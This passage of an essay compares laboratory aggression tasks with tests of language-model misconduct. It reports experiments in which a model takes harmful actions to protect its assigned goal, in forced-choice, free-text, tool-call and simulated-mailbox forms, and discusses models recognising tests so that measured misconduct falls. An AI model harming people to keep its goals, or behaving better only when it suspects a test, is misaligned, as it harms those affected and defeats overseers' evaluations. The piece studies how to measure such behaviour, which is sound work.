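The strongest defence of these tests is that ethical rules exclude most alternatives. McCarthy and Elson note that the mildest harm everyone would call aggression is probably also the most severe harm a laboratory may allow. That is a good reason to study mild harm, but it doesn't justify drawing conclusions about assault from the results.

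### What the tasks leave out

Participants in the noise task can reply to their opponent only with noise, whereas a person insulted by a stranger in ordinary life can object, make a joke or leave. A participant might mean one very loud blast as a warning or a series of quiet ones as a peace offering, but the computer doesn't respond to either. In two of Elson and colleagues' data sets, the opponent's noise in the previous round explained about a third or more of the variation in what participants chose next, so many were partly matching what they had just heard.

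Some versions of the noise task let participants choose no noise at all, and Lobbestael and colleagues explicitly told them they could. In another task, participants choose 11 of 30 puzzles for someone who can win a prize by solving them, so they can help by choosing easy puzzles or hurt by choosing hard ones. Kjaervik et al. (2024) present meta-analytic evidence for this task as a measure of both helping and hurting. But a participant who thinks prizes should be earned might choose hard puzzles without meaning any harm.

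The experimenter also permits the harm, whereas a person who attacks someone in the street has no such permission. In the noise task, participants are told to choose a blast, their opponent has supposedly agreed to take part, and nobody will disapprove afterwards. Participants may also guess the study's purpose, especially if someone insults them and then gives them a means of revenge. Many recruits guessed it in Hilgard and colleagues' *Doom II* experiment. McCarthy and Elson add that some participants might hide their suspicions and act aggressively because they think that is the quickest way to get paid and go home.

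The link with real violence is the least certain. Ferguson and Rueda (2009), in *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test*, gave the noise task to 103 students. The loudness they chose correlated at 0.15 with their scores on an aggressiveness questionnaire and at −0.05 with the violent crimes they admitted to. With so few people, the true correlation with violent crime could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.14, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely in this group. Students also commit few violent crimes, which makes a link harder to find.

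Researchers still disagree about how well the task reflects aggression outside the laboratory. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* says that it corresponds well to real-world aggression, citing a review by Warburton and Bushman. Hernandez Pena et al. (2026), in *Future Directions in Aggression Research*, list the difficulty of applying results to real situations as a weakness of laboratory tasks. A few researchers have moved the task closer to ordinary life. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, romantic partners played it face to face and could change only the loudness.

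### The same conflict in three forms

Tests of language models often restrict the answer in a similar way. Tice and colleagues' scenarios offer only two actions, which rules out requesting more information or proposing a third course.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how much the form of the answer matters. They wrote 94 short fictional scenarios in which the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could keep its goal only by doing harm, and asked for the answer in three forms. In the first, the model had to choose between two labels, and the researchers calculated the rate of harmful choices from the probabilities it assigned to the labels. In the second, it described its next action in a sentence. In the third, it had to call one of five software tools.

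| Form of answer | Harmful share of all answers | Share of answers that settled the conflict | Harmful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 37.5% | 100% (by design) | 37.5% |
| Free text | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |

An answer settled the conflict if the model either did the harm or refused and gave up the goal. The first share is the product of the other two (for tool calls, 0.869 × 0.849 = 0.738). The last column gives the fairest comparison, because a forced choice leaves no room for an unsettled answer. By that measure, the harmful share more than doubled between the forced choice and the tool call, although the conflicts were the same. The experiment doesn't show why the share rose, and it tested only one model.

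The gap between forced-choice and tool-call results is larger than many reported effects of training text, such as the 14-point fall in the misalignment rate when Tice and colleagues deleted most text about AI from the training data. A difference of that size between two studies could easily come from the form of the answer, so models can be compared only if they were given the same test.

Jaipersaud and Creager also ran a simpler test without the stories, in which the model first chose a label and then acted through one of two tools. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after choosing the label for harm, and 3% of the time after choosing the label for refusal. But the earlier choice was still in the prompt when the model acted, and the tools matched the labels. The result therefore shows that the model acted consistently with that choice, not that a multiple-choice test predicts what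 it would do without being asked to choose first.

### When the model has to find the conflict

The researchers then placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model worked through several steps. When the prompt stated the harmful action and the relevant messages were open, 45.3% of runs ended in harm. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out the action, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

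In the last figure, 84% of runs never settled the conflict, so the figure may not reflect good behaviour. Among the runs that did settle it, roughly one in six ended in harm. The unsettled runs can include a model that reports the problem to someone and a model that never finds the relevant message. A developer would want the first, but the second might do harm once it became better at searching. The noise task would have the same problem if most participants never found the volume control.

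The choice of conflicts also affects the rate. The researchers had the model rank 14 goals by importance and, separately, 18 harms by severity. The two rankings explained over half of the variation in its choices on combinations held out of the analysis. A test that uses goals the model ranks as more important will therefore make the same model look more dangerous. Laboratories that use the noise task have a similar problem. Elson and colleagues found that the loudest setting ranged from 95 to 115 decibels, a fourfold difference in perceived loudness.

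### Stories, suspicion and graders

A fictional scenario also resembles the noise task in that nobody really gets hurt. A model might treat the scenario as a request for an exciting plot, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect Claude did. Its misconduct would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, however, fictional context made the model choose harm less often. By their fitted line, if the model was evenly split on a conflict stated in a few plain lines, its chance of choosing harm inside the story was below one in 1,000. The stories also added detail, so we can't tell whether the fiction or the detail made the difference. Either way, a developer can't assume that fiction exaggerates misconduct and adjust the rate downwards. The ranking of conflicts by risk changed less (a rank correlation of 0.69), so a short test may be better for finding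 the riskiest conflicts than for estimating how often a model would do harm.

A model may also recognise a test, as some of Hilgard and colleagues' students did. This matters most if the training text changes how often the model recognises tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of cases when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the first recognises 30% of tests, its measured rate will be 14%. If the second recognises 70%, its rate will be 6%. The second training text would seem to have more than halved the misconduct, although both models behave the same way outside tests. OpenAI raised this possibility about its own documents on AI conduct. Students might not admit to having recognised a test, and researchers who search a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion can likewise miss suspicion that the model didn't write down.

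The last difficulty is that people or other language models have to judge whether a free-form answer was harmful, and some criteria are loose, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of cheating. One of the two researchers checked 30 of the mailbox runs and agreed with the language model used as a grader on 25. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

Grading errors matter most when misconduct is rare. A rate of 2.8% in 1,880 runs is about 53 harmful runs. If the grader wrongly called 3% of the other runs harmful, it would add about 55 more and roughly double the measured rate.

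### Rules for testing a training text

Researchers should decide how to score a test before they see the results. For a language model, they need to specify what counts as harm, who or what will grade the answers, and whether unsettled cases count in the total. In *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science*, Hyatt recommends that researchers publish their predictions in advance and also share their data and analysis code, so that readers can check whether another score would change the conclusion. A score chosen in advance can still be a bad one, as Lobbestael and colleagues point out, so researchers also need a reason for choosing it.

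The test should include a harmless option that a sensible person might take. Elson and colleagues would rather let participants leave or talk to the opponent than have them set the noise to zero, partly because zeros distort the averages. An AI agent could have a tool for reporting the conflict to its operator. The results should then give separate figures for harm, refusal, reporting and failure to decide.

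Tests should present the same conflict in several forms, including at least multiple choice, free text and tool use. If a training text lowers the share of harmful responses only in multiple-choice questions, developers have learned just that it changes the model's answers to such questions. They would need to see the same effect in tool calls before expecting the text to make an agent safer.

Some tests should be unlike anything in the training text. New questions in the same format aren't enough, because a model can learn the format. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on transcripts close to their tests improved the results much less than training on a better set of examples did. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect of the documents was weaker in tests that were less like them. A developer who trains a model on stories about AI agents and money could hold out tests about medical records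 or a disagreement with a colleague.

The comparison also needs a control text on the same topic. To find out how stories about embezzling AI agents affect a model, a developer could train another copy on equally long stories in which AI agents handle the same accounts and nothing goes wrong. Hilgard and colleagues' two versions of *Doom II* served the same purpose. OpenAI's experiment had no such control. Its documents about good AI and about bad AI both seemed to help in conversations. Neutral documents about AI would have shown whether that effect depended on the conduct described or whether any text about AI would have produced it.
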